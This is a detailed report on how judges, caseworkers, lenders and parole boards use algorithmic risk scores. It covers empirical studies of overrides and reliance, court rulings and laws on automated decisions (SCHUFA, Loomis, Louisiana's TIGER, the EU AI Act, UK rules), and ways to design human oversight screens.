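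By this method, 90% of the judges had more misconduct among the people they released than the tool would have had. On average, their discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The other 10% did better than the tool. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, so the differences between judges were probably not just luck.

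The comparison with random release has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share of judges could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. The 90% figure has a standard error of only 6 points, but it depends on the lines being right. If we use only the best and worst cases for the people in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anything from 0% to 98%. A more cautious estimate, which extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge, still put the share at 87% or more.

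The estimates also imply, oddly, that judges were on the whole jailing the safer defendants. Released defendants had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, while the line gives 14.7% for all defendants. Since judges released 83%, the 17% they jailed would have had a rate of only about 9% if released. This could be true, because many people were in jail for lack of money and not because a judge thought them dangerous. But the margin of error on the 14.7% is wide enough for the jailed group's rate to be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

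Ashesh Rambachan also studied bail judges, using the New York data from Kleinberg and colleagues' study but assuming less about what judges want. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The two results are compatible, since "at least 20%" could be 90%, but the lower figure needs fewer assumptions.

### What the better judges did

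The judges who beat the tool overrode it about as often as the others did, so a court could not have identified them from override rates. Both groups treated the facts in the score in much the same way, but they differed in how they used facts that the tool left out. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, though such a charge did help to predict misconduct.

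After judges heard a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime, they released 5.4 percentage points fewer people over their next four shifts, though the later defendants had no connection to that case. The drop came from the weaker judges and mostly affected people the tool recommended releasing. Angelova and colleagues found no sign that the drop reduced misconduct among those released.

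The researchers conclude that the better judges made better use of private information. But these judges were also 9.3 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, the better judges may have been no better at predicting it. Defendants benefit either way, but a court that wanted its other judges to do as well would need to know whether they should change which defendants they release or what conditions they set.

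This city's judges seem to have done worse than the Dane County commissioner, whom the tool there did not clearly outperform. One reason may be that they had less to add. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video, and the prosecutor was almost never there. The tests also differed. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the tool's cut-off to match each judge, while the Dane County comparison used the county's own harsh cut-off.

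### The jump at the cut-off

The 1-to-6 score for a new arrest comes from a more detailed 30-point scale, which judges do not see unless they work it out. Two defendants one point apart on that scale can therefore get opposite recommendations. The release rate drops by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changes from release to detention. That drop is too sudden to reflect the defendants' actual risk, so judges must be reacting to something on the page.

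The judges may be reacting to the score instead of the recommendation, because the score they see rises from 5 to 6, the highest on the scale, at exactly the same point. A judge who looked only at the score would also become harsher there. In Kentucky, Albright could subtract the effect of the label because judges had used it before the recommendations were introduced. This city's judges had received scores and recommendations together since the mid-2000s, so the 14 points combine the effects of both.

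The drop was nearly the same for the better and the weaker judges, so a greater willingness to resist the tool at the cut-off does not explain why some judges were better.

### When Allegheny County's scores were wrong

For more than a year, Allegheny County's first screening tool showed staff some wrong scores because database queries returned zeros for facts about a family that should have counted. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores staff saw between August 2016 and December 2017 with the scores they should have seen. Most were the same or close, but some families got the "mandatory" label by mistake and others should have had it but did not. A screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop a referral with that label.

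Of the referrals with the label, staff sent 66% for investigation, but they sent only 57% of those labeled by mistake. They did better when scores were too low. Among referrals shown with a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

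The staff gave the tool some weight. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. Among referrals that met the threshold for the label under the researchers' recalculated scores, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues say staff could identify cases where the tool was wrong. But a screener could have produced these results without noticing any error. She could hear the allegation and open the same records that the tool should have used, so she may have decided from those and paid little attention to the score. Relying on the records protects families when the score was calculated without part of their file, but not when the file itself is misleading, for example because neighbours reported one family ten times over a private quarrel.

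The protection was also incomplete, since staff still investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled referrals. Some of these families may have received a visit only because of the label, but the study cannot show how many, because screeners might have found good reasons to investigate many of them anyway.

Hindsight may explain a little of the pattern. The recalculated scores used later records, which might, for example, name a different adult as the perpetrator. If an investigation uncovered facts that raised a family's recalculated score, the original score would look too low in exactly the cases that staff had investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes in the records mattered much less than the false zeros.

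### A recommendation that judges did not read

An override rate means little if officials never look at the recommendation. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal judges in five Pennsylvania counties about a sentencing tool the state introduced in July 2020. Nearly all ignored it. One judge could not believe the county was using such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Only two judges consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision.

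The tool scores a defendant's risk of a new conviction within three years from 0 to 18, but judges see only advice based on the score. If the risk is either low or high, the sentencing form shows the same words, "Additional Information", which is a suggestion to order a report on the defendant's background. If the risk is in between, the form shows "NA". An earlier version showed the score and how it compared with other people's, but the state's sentencing commission removed both after years of public objections, many about racial bias.

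Some judges were already in the habit of ordering a background report in every trial case, while others almost never did. The first group would appear to always follow "Additional Information" and the second to constantly override it, even though these patterns had nothing to do with the tool.

Following the advice could also harm the people it was supposed to help. A report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail waiting for a sentence that would have been short. One judge refused to make someone wait eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

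Most of these judges did not oppose forecasts. Over half wanted different information, such as how various sentences affect reoffending, and one said it would be better if the form just said "high, moderate, or low". Another pointed out that judges might still guess at the hidden forecast. They know that the phrase "Additional Information" comes from a risk tool, so they may take it as a hint that the defendant is dangerous, when it could equally mean that he is one of the safest.

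Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part. But those who did were probably more interested in risk tools than most judges, so the rest are unlikely to have used this tool more. The commission's figures also show no change in how often judges ordered reports.

### Information, advice and cover

Pretrial judges seem to use their scores more, though not always as designers intended. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large US courts and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of them. The judges' names in the paper are pseudonyms.

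Judge Johnson described the score as neutral information about a person's risk. He said it came with no instruction to hold anyone, and he could take it into account "as you will". Judge Brown said a high score meant that the person should "probably not be released", and he looked at the file to see whether he agreed "with its recommendation". The courts used different tools, so the judges' descriptions may differ because the tools presented scores differently.

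When Judge Brown had no time to read the file, he also used the score to predict whether the prosecutor was likely to ask for detention, which gave him one less thing to worry about. The score was designed to predict missed court dates and rearrests, but he used it to forecast a colleague's behaviour, like the bank employee who read a default risk as a forecast of the credit committee's decision.

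Other judges set the score aside when it clashed with their view of the charge. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old man caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, whose high score came from a long criminal record. She rejected the strict conditions that pretrial staff recommended. Months later, Esthappan watched her detain a man with a low score who had been carrying an extended magazine, which lets a gun fire more rounds before reloading. The tool did not factor in weapons. A court that only counted overrides would record one as lenient and one as harsh, but not that the first was about how much an old record should matter and the second about a fact missing from the score.

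Judge Hall described using scores for protection when he does something a victim opposes. "If I'm being honest, sometimes we'll use it as a justification," he said. If a victim wants the defendant locked up, he can explain that the law and the score guide his decision. His account is some of the most direct evidence for the idea, found in Albright's work and in McLaughlin and Spiess's, that judges consider blame when deciding whether to follow a tool.

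It is unclear whether the score changed Judge Hall's decisions. He may have meant to release these defendants anyway and used the score only to explain his decisions. Or he may not have dared to release them without it, in which case the score changed the outcome but not his view of the risk. His court's records would show agreement with the tool in both cases.

Esthappan argues that judges invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. Some of his examples don't fit this well, since Judge Hall used the score to justify a release and Judge Garcia rejected a high score as too harsh. Interviews with 27 people can show that judges use scores in these ways, but not how often.

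In a national survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the risk scores, while 79% said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. Some judges may therefore be following recommendations based on scores they doubt. It is also possible that their disagreement with the score didn't affect the recommendation, since a judge who thinks a score of 4 should have been a 3 might get the same recommendation from either.

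### How call screeners worked around the score

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed staff who use the Allegheny tool. How much staff relied on it depended partly on what they knew about a family that was missing from the model's data, and on how they rated the tool's abilities against their own. It also depended on pressure from the organisation and on their sense that the model was predicting something other than what they were trying to decide.

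That last reason is sensible, because the score forecasts a removal from home within two years, while the screener has to decide whether somebody should visit now. She can accept the forecast completely and still close the referral. If her manager counts that as an override, it will look like distrust of the model.

The staff had to work out much of this for themselves. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), which summarises the study, reports that they received very little information about how the tool worked, thought it unreliable because it behaved in unexpected ways, and made a shared game of learning about it. Such a game can teach staff which facts raise the score, but it is a poor way to learn whether the score is right, because a child may be removed up to two years after the call, or not at all.

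A related study examined how this scepticism affected racial gaps. It originally estimated that the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children whose referrals led to an investigation, and that workers' decisions reduced this to 9%. The researchers later reran the analysis on corrected county data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022), so the original figures are best treated as approximate. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by one of the researchers, uses the revised figures and still concludes that workers reduced the disparity.

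One worker said that someone's having been in prison ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If Black parents are more likely to have such old records, ignoring the records will narrow the racial gap even if the worker isn't thinking about race. The worker may be wrong about the forecast, since an old prison sentence could still help predict a child's removal from home, but the sentence may be a poor reason to send an investigator this week.

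The study compares workers who use the tool with a tool that decides alone, which the county has never had. It does not show that the racial gap would be smaller if workers had no tool. For example, the gap could be 12 percentage points with workers alone, 20 with the tool alone and 9 with workers using the tool. Workers and the tool together would then produce a smaller gap than either would alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the gap narrowed slightly after the tool arrived, as the share of Black children whose cases staff investigated fell a little and the share of white children rose.

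### Do courts rely too much on scores?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the research on courts gives no sign that judges let a machine decide for them, which many lawyers fear because of experiments on automation bias. Judges often override recommendations, and the Dane County trial found no significant effect on case outcomes. In Virginia the recommendations lost influence over time, whereas growing dependence would have given them more. Angelova and colleagues' results also suggest that most judges in the city they studied relied on the tool too little, since they would have done better by overriding it less.

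The review's other conclusion, that risk tools have had very modest effects, is also reasonable, but some of the estimates behind it are larger than they sound. A 2019 analysis of 22 studies by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, which the review cites, found that risk tools multiplied the odds of incarceration by 0.63. That would lower a rate of 50% to 39%, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call a small reduction. The better reason to doubt the effect is that more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

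The evidence against over-reliance is weaker than the evidence for modest effects. In Dane County, the commissioner's decisions matched the recommendations roughly 70% of the time when he had not seen them. The review mistakenly reports 70% as the rate at which judges followed recommendations they had seen. Frequent overrides don't rule out over-reliance either, because a judge who rejects half of the advice may still accept bad advice in the other half.

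A better test is to look at cases where the advice was wrong, as Bushway, Owens and Piehl did in their study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the study found that judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. In the latter cases, judges in a real court deferred to mistaken advice, although it came from sentencing guidelines and not from a forecast.

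Judge Brown relies on the score when he has not read the file, which is also very close to the mental shortcut for which the review finds no evidence. The review does not cite Albright's study, in which recommendations had a large effect near the cut-off. That effect would count as over-reliance only if the advice was bad.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature systematically, and they limit their conclusions to criminal courts, mostly in the United States. Those conclusions may not hold for officials who are less independent than judges. Immigration officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, and an officer who answers to an agency has more to fear from disagreeing with its software than a judge does.

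Newer staff may not handle wrong scores as well as the Allegheny screeners did. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that those screeners had learned to read a family's records before the tool existed. Someone hired in 2020 has never done the job without it. To test this, researchers would need another error like the first, but the county has since fixed the fault that caused it.

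## How law classifies a score: information, advice or decision

Judges and caseworkers largely decide for themselves how much weight to give a score, but courts and legislatures can attach legal consequences to it. How the law classifies the score (as information, advice or the decision itself) may determine whether a lender owes an applicant an explanation or a prisoner gets a hearing.

### SCHUFA and the gap in protection

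SCHUFA is a private German company that scores consumers and sends the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. The company told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only sent information to its business partners and that they made the decisions.

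Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's position that only the bank could have made such a decision.

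The judges considered three conditions. First, there must be a decision, and they read that word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which nobody disputed because a computer produced the score. Third, the decision must seriously affect the person. On this point the judges relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low.

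The judges asked whether SCHUFA's calculation was automated, not whether the bank's refusal was, so a bank can't take a score outside Article 22 just by having an employee sign the refusal. How the employee uses the score still matters, because the ruling covers only scores on which the lender "draws strongly".

The CJEU also argued that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the score's logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no automated decision. She might be entitled to one from the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't have the information. The safeguards in Article 22 would also not apply to the calculation that had, in practice, determined the outcome of her application.

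SCHUFA was right that a credit score is a forecast of repayment. Each bank chooses its own cut-off for refusing credit. Under the court's test, the same calculation is a decision if a bank follows it closely but only information if a bank treats it as one fact among many, and the agency may not know how each bank uses it. The ruling makes more sense as a rule about explanations than as a rule about responsibility, because only the agency can explain the score, but it can't explain or change a bank's cut-off.

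The court gave no figure for "draws strongly". The finding that low scores nearly always lead to refusal is weaker evidence of strong reliance than it seems, because a bank might have refused many of the same people without the score. A sharp drop in approvals at the bank's cut-off, like the drop in releases that Angelova and colleagues found among bail judges, would be better evidence.

If a score counts as an automated decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards, and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. The German court had doubted whether German law met the conditions for the second exception, because it regulates the use of credit scores but not their production. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to that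 court to decide whether the German exemption applies.

### What an explanation has to contain

In the next dispute, a mobile phone operator in Austria turned a customer away because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation of such a decision must enable the customer to understand and challenge it. The judgment itself, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), requires an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, as quoted by the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen.

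Handing over a formula would not meet that standard, because most people could not understand it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how much different data would have changed the result. An agency might say, for example, that the score would have been 15 points higher without two late payments. A useful explanation also needs the phone operator's cut-off, so that the customer knows whether 15 points would have been enough.

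A company can no longer withhold requested information solely by claiming trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did with its weights. It must disclose the information to a court or data protection authority, which then assesses the claim, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. Its draft would let companies use the exception for contracts even where a person could have made the same decision. That would make automated refusals easier to justify. But the draft does not redefine "decision", so it would not change the court's reading of that word.

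### Louisiana turns a rating into a bar

A German bank may still lend to someone with a poor score. Louisiana's parole board has no such freedom. Under the Louisiana State Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, the board can normally grant parole only by a unanimous vote, and only to a prisoner who meets five conditions:

- no major disciplinary offence in the 36 months before becoming eligible
- 100 hours of pre-release classes, if the prison offers them
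- substance-abuse treatment, where it applies
- a literacy, basic education or job-skills course, or a high-school equivalency certificate
- a low-risk rating from a validated tool that the corrections secretary has approved

A moderate rating from TIGER, the state's tool, is enough by itself to make a prisoner ineligible, though ProPublica overstated this in calling the rating the sole measure of eligibility. The rating is also the condition that prisoners can do least about. It is based mostly on facts about their past, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations, and nothing they do in prison to reform counts towards it.

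An older provision, still in force later in the same statute, told the corrections department to plan, by January 2012, for a risk tool available to the board "for consideration and use" in its decisions. Legislators then saw the score as information. The low-risk condition also predates 2024, since the Louisiana State Legislature's *SB No. 5*, from that year's special session, shows it as existing text, relettered. Previously, some prisoners who met certain benchmarks could win parole by a majority vote. The 2024 law required both the benchmarks and a unanimous vote.

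This part of the statute sets conditions for granting parole, but the state applies them before any hearing. According to the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the board schedules a hearing only after a prisoner has met the risk threshold and the other requirements. A board member who suspects a rating is wrong, as one did in Alonzo Allen's case, therefore has no hearing at which to ask about it.

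Critics are mostly right that TIGER wasn't built for this, since its original purpose was to match prisoners with classes and counselling. But the lawyer Keith Nordyke and the sociologist Ed Shihadeh, who developed it at LSU, had also promoted it for parole. *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an LSU article, described the tool as guiding decisions about who should be released. Nordyke used a low score to argue for a client's release in 2016, before the state had adopted TIGER. The developers accepted it as information for a parole board, which is very different from using it to stop the board from considering a case.

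TIGER predicts recidivism from the outcomes of more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana's prisons over 15 years. LSU describes recidivism in the state as a return to prison within five years. If the model uses that definition, it partly predicts what parole officers and the board will do. The board revoked parole after a hearing for 96 people in 2024 and 195 in 2025, but it also held more than twice as many of these hearings, so the rise doesn't show that parolees behaved worse.

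The university puts TIGER's accuracy at 80% or more, compared with 62% for the 13-question form it replaced. When 42% of released prisoners return, predicting that nobody will return is right 58% of the time. The old form was barely better than that, and TIGER is much better. But overall accuracy does not show how many people with a moderate rating would have stayed out of prison, and the law now harms those people by mistake.

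The statute also doesn't set the cut-off between "low" and "moderate", so the department could change who gets a hearing by moving it, without a vote in the legislature. Much of the policy depends on the cut-off, as it does in Kentucky's bail law. When ProPublica reported on the law in 2025, about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole.

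Parole has become rare since the law changed. The board released 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before, according to ProPublica. The ratings account for only part of the drop. At least 70 hearings were cancelled because of them between August and mid-December 2024, but the board also has new members and now requires unanimous votes and a longer clean record. Its executive director says that more of the remaining prisoners have convictions for violence or sex offences.

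Many of the people whose TIGER rating bars them from applying for parole will leave prison anyway, because the law releases them early for good behaviour. In 2025 the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole began reviewing risk and needs information for this group to decide whether they should have special conditions of supervision. Using the same assessment to plan releases is close to TIGER's original purpose.

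### Whether the bar is constitutional

The US Constitution forbids laws that retroactively increase the punishment for a crime. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that Louisiana's law appears to do this, because people have traditionally regarded the chance of parole as part of a sentence. The law applies to prisoners who committed their crimes before August 1, 2024. The state has almost entirely abolished parole for later crimes.

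The argument depends heavily on how the score works. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that a prisoner who challenges a retroactive change to parole rules must show a significant risk of longer imprisonment. That is hard to show if the board may ignore a new score, but it should be easier if a moderate rating removes the hearing altogether. The state could reply that parole was always discretionary and that someone like Calvin Alexander might have been denied parole even with a hearing.

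No court appears to have ruled on this argument by late 2026, and the Louisiana State Legislature has kept the requirement. Its *Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026), which took effect in August, tidied the parole rules for people who committed their crimes as juveniles but left the low-risk condition in place. The nearest comparable lawsuit is in Tennessee, where two prisoners are suing members of the state's parole board, who denied them parole on the basis of a tool called Strong-R. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Thomas v. Montgomery*, lists the case as ongoing. A ruling there might not settle Louisiana's case, because the Tennessee prisoners at least had a board decision to challenge.

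### Loomis: a score may inform a sentence

Wisconsin's judges have tried to ensure that risk scores serve only as information in sentencing. In 2013 prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales. The judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

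Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, he was entitled to a sentence based on himself and not on a group, and the tool took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016) but limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider it when deciding whether someone could safely stay in the community, as long as it isn't the deciding factor, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

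Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges could "consider" a score but not "rely on" it. That distinction seems hard for a judge to maintain. Suppose a judge has weighed everything else in a case and is undecided between probation and prison, and a high score tips her towards prison. The score was one factor among many, but without it the defendant would have received probation. There is little reason to show judges a score unless it sometimes tips a case, and in those cases it determines the outcome.

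The court could uphold the sentence because the trial judge had said that he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. He may have been right, but judges often can't tell reliably what they would otherwise have done. In the same state, the Dane County commissioner was sure that the PSA had improved his decisions, but a randomised trial found no significant effect on outcomes. The requirement to give independent reasons is easier to enforce, since an appeal court can read them. But a judge swayed by a score can usually find other reasons in a long criminal record.

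The court also ordered that any sentencing report with a COMPAS score include written warnings. They tell the judge that:

- the company treats the formula as a trade secret
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, and not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population
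- its developers did not design it for sentencing

No published study seems to have tested whether these warnings change how judges read a score. A note on the case in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) predicted that they would do little, partly because judges cannot learn from them how strong the criticisms are. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate minority defendants' risk cannot know whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or a 4. The European Commission's experiment with hiring and lending professionals gives this prediction some support, because a warning about discrimination did not make them follow a biased model less. But they followed neither of the experiment's two models closely, so the warning could not have reduced their reliance by much.

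Wisconsin could test the warnings by adding them to a randomly chosen half of its reports. If they work, judges' sentences in that half should depend less on the score. The trial would also need to measure whether the warnings make judges ignore the score even where it is accurate.

### Predictions, recommendations and decisions in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Although the definition lists these outputs separately, the Act's duties depend mostly on what a system is used for. The "high-risk" uses in Annex III include credit scoring, assessing for law enforcement the risk that someone will reoffend, and helping judges apply the law to the facts.

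A system on that list can escape the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence decisions. Examples include systems that do preparatory work and systems that detect departures from past patterns of decisions. The latter resemble the "synthetic crowdsourcing" that Laqueur and Copus proposed for parole boards. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics or predicting their behaviour. Nearly every risk score about an individual does this. A bank's credit model is therefore high-risk whether the loan officer sees "20% chance of default" or "refuse".

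Human involvement matters more under the Act's bans. One prohibits using an AI system to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to criminal activity. A model that is illegal as the only basis for suspicion could therefore be legal as support for a detective who already has evidence.

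Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system provides "information or recommendations" for human decisions. The drafters included "information" evidently because they recognised that people can defer to a forecast even when it comes without a recommendation.

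Under Article 26, a bank or agency that uses a high-risk system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither this article nor Article 14 requires it to measure whether these people catch the system's errors. An agency could comply by training its staff about automation bias and giving them an override button, but staff who are aware of the bias may still not resist it, so the oversight may not work.

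Most of these duties do not apply yet. The bans took effect in February 2025. The high-risk rules, including Article 14, were due to follow in August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to delay them until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Systems that public authorities already use have until August 2030 to comply. For now, someone refused a loan in the EU because of a score has to rely mainly on the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment.

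### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The new rules on automated decisions, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, took effect in February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

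The UK rules are more permissive than the EU's. Companies may generally automate significant decisions, with tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. A lender that can show meaningful human involvement avoids these duties, so it has a reason to have an employee consider the score before it refuses an application.

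In the SCHUFA judgment, the EU court looked at the company that produced the score and asked how strongly the bank drew on it. The UK test is whether the person who takes the decision is meaningfully involved. Suppose an employee of a British lender opens each file, sees a score below the cut-off and clicks "refuse" after five seconds. Her involvement is probably not meaningful, so the applicant keeps the right to contest an automated decision. If she spends ten minutes on the applicant's bank statements and could have approved the loan, her involvement is probably meaningful, even if she refuses everyone below the cut-off.

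Both employees would have an override rate of zero. To tell them apart, a regulator would need other evidence, such as how long each file was open, what the employee could see and whether she had the authority to approve a loan against the score. Even that evidence is limited, because someone can spend ten minutes reading a file carefully but look only for reasons to agree with the score.

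## Designing human oversight around what the output says

A regulator can check that a loan officer spent ten minutes on a file, but not that she would have noticed a mistake in it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 oversight policies, which mainly ask people to judge an algorithm's output and override it when it is wrong. Green, who also ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, argues that the policies take this ability for granted, although the evidence suggests that people lack it. He finds that the policies therefore make faulty tools look safe and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm, because a person made the final decision.

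Green would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the tool. But nobody can test how a county's judges respond to a tool they have never seen. A small trial before full adoption would help if legislators let it finish, but Iowa's legislators did not. Policymakers have mostly carried on as before. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as fast becoming the standard safeguard in US rules for government AI.

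### Whether people add anything

Several trials support Green's critics. Dane County's commissioner imposed less needless cash bail than following the tool would have, and Grimon and Mills estimate that Colorado's teams did better than a rule that followed the score. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examined recruiters who could start from an AI's suggestions or skip them. On its measure of gender balance, where higher means more equal, the suggestions alone scored at most 0.699, and the candidates recruiters picked from them scored 0.791. Searches without the suggestions scored 0.813, and searches made after looking at suggestions scored higher still. But recruiters chose when to skip the suggestions, so the vacancies may have differed too.

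An experiment with law-school admission questions shows how much can depend on presentation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right and four wrong.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
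| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Someone who always copied the model would have scored 60%. People who saw only its answers did worse, and people who also read its explanations did better, although they still missed more than half of its mistakes. In a similar study with visual puzzles, people who read the model's explanations corrected only 16% of its wrong answers, the lowest share of any group, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. Perhaps people can check a verbal argument line by line but can't check a description of shapes that way. Each group had 20 people, so the figures are rough.

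Green is right that having a reviewer doesn't guarantee good outcomes. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied made outcomes worse. But reviewers sometimes improve outcomes, and a court or bank has some control over the conditions that affect whether they help, starting with what it shows them on the screen.

### Name the event and the action

The simplest change is to replace "Risk: 15" with a sentence that names the event, the period and the action the forecast assumes. In Allegheny County, the sentence might read, "If we investigate, there is a 14% chance that a judge will remove this child within two years." A screener could then see that the number does not measure how urgent today's call is.

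*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a tool that judges and police in the Basque Country use to score the risk of severe violence by a partner. Many of them reportedly lacked the training to interpret the scores and did not know how to weigh them.

No experiment seems to have tested a clearer label by itself. The closest evidence comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns court rulings in debt cases where the defendant never responded. Reviewers checked each file against specific legal requirements. With AI answers that cited the documents, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and they usually worked faster. Each answer concerned one named requirement, and reviewers could check it against the file. A forecast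 is harder to check because no page in the file shows whether a borrower will default, but a screen can at least show which records the forecast is based on.

An exact label may make a tool less persuasive. Staff who learn that a score predicts a judge's decision may use it less, and an agency that has paid for the tool may prefer the word "risk".

### Show a forecast without advice

If the recommendation is removed, people no longer have to disobey an instruction to decide differently. Participants in the crisis-line experiment followed flags less than recommendations, and Colorado's score, shown without a recommendation, probably helped children. But participants in Green and Chen's loan experiment became more risk-averse after seeing forecasts with no advice. Officials may also treat a score alone as advice once they know the usual cut-off.

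Leaving out the advice also makes decisions less consistent. If one loan officer accepts a default risk of up to 10% and a colleague accepts up to 20%, an applicant with a forecast risk of 15% gets a loan only if the colleague handles the application.

It isn't clear how much a screen should tell people about the forecast's reliability. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about meals for someone with diabetes, and they were more accurate when they saw how confident the AI was. Probabilities did not help with the law questions in Cohen and colleagues' study. Neither finding applies directly to risk scores, because the percentages in those studies expressed how likely the AI's answer was to be right, whereas a risk score's percentage is the answer itself. A model will report 15% whether its data include three defaults among 20 similar borrowers or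 1,500 among 10,000, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 36% in the first case and is very close to 15% in the second. A screen could show this difference by giving the number of similar past cases.

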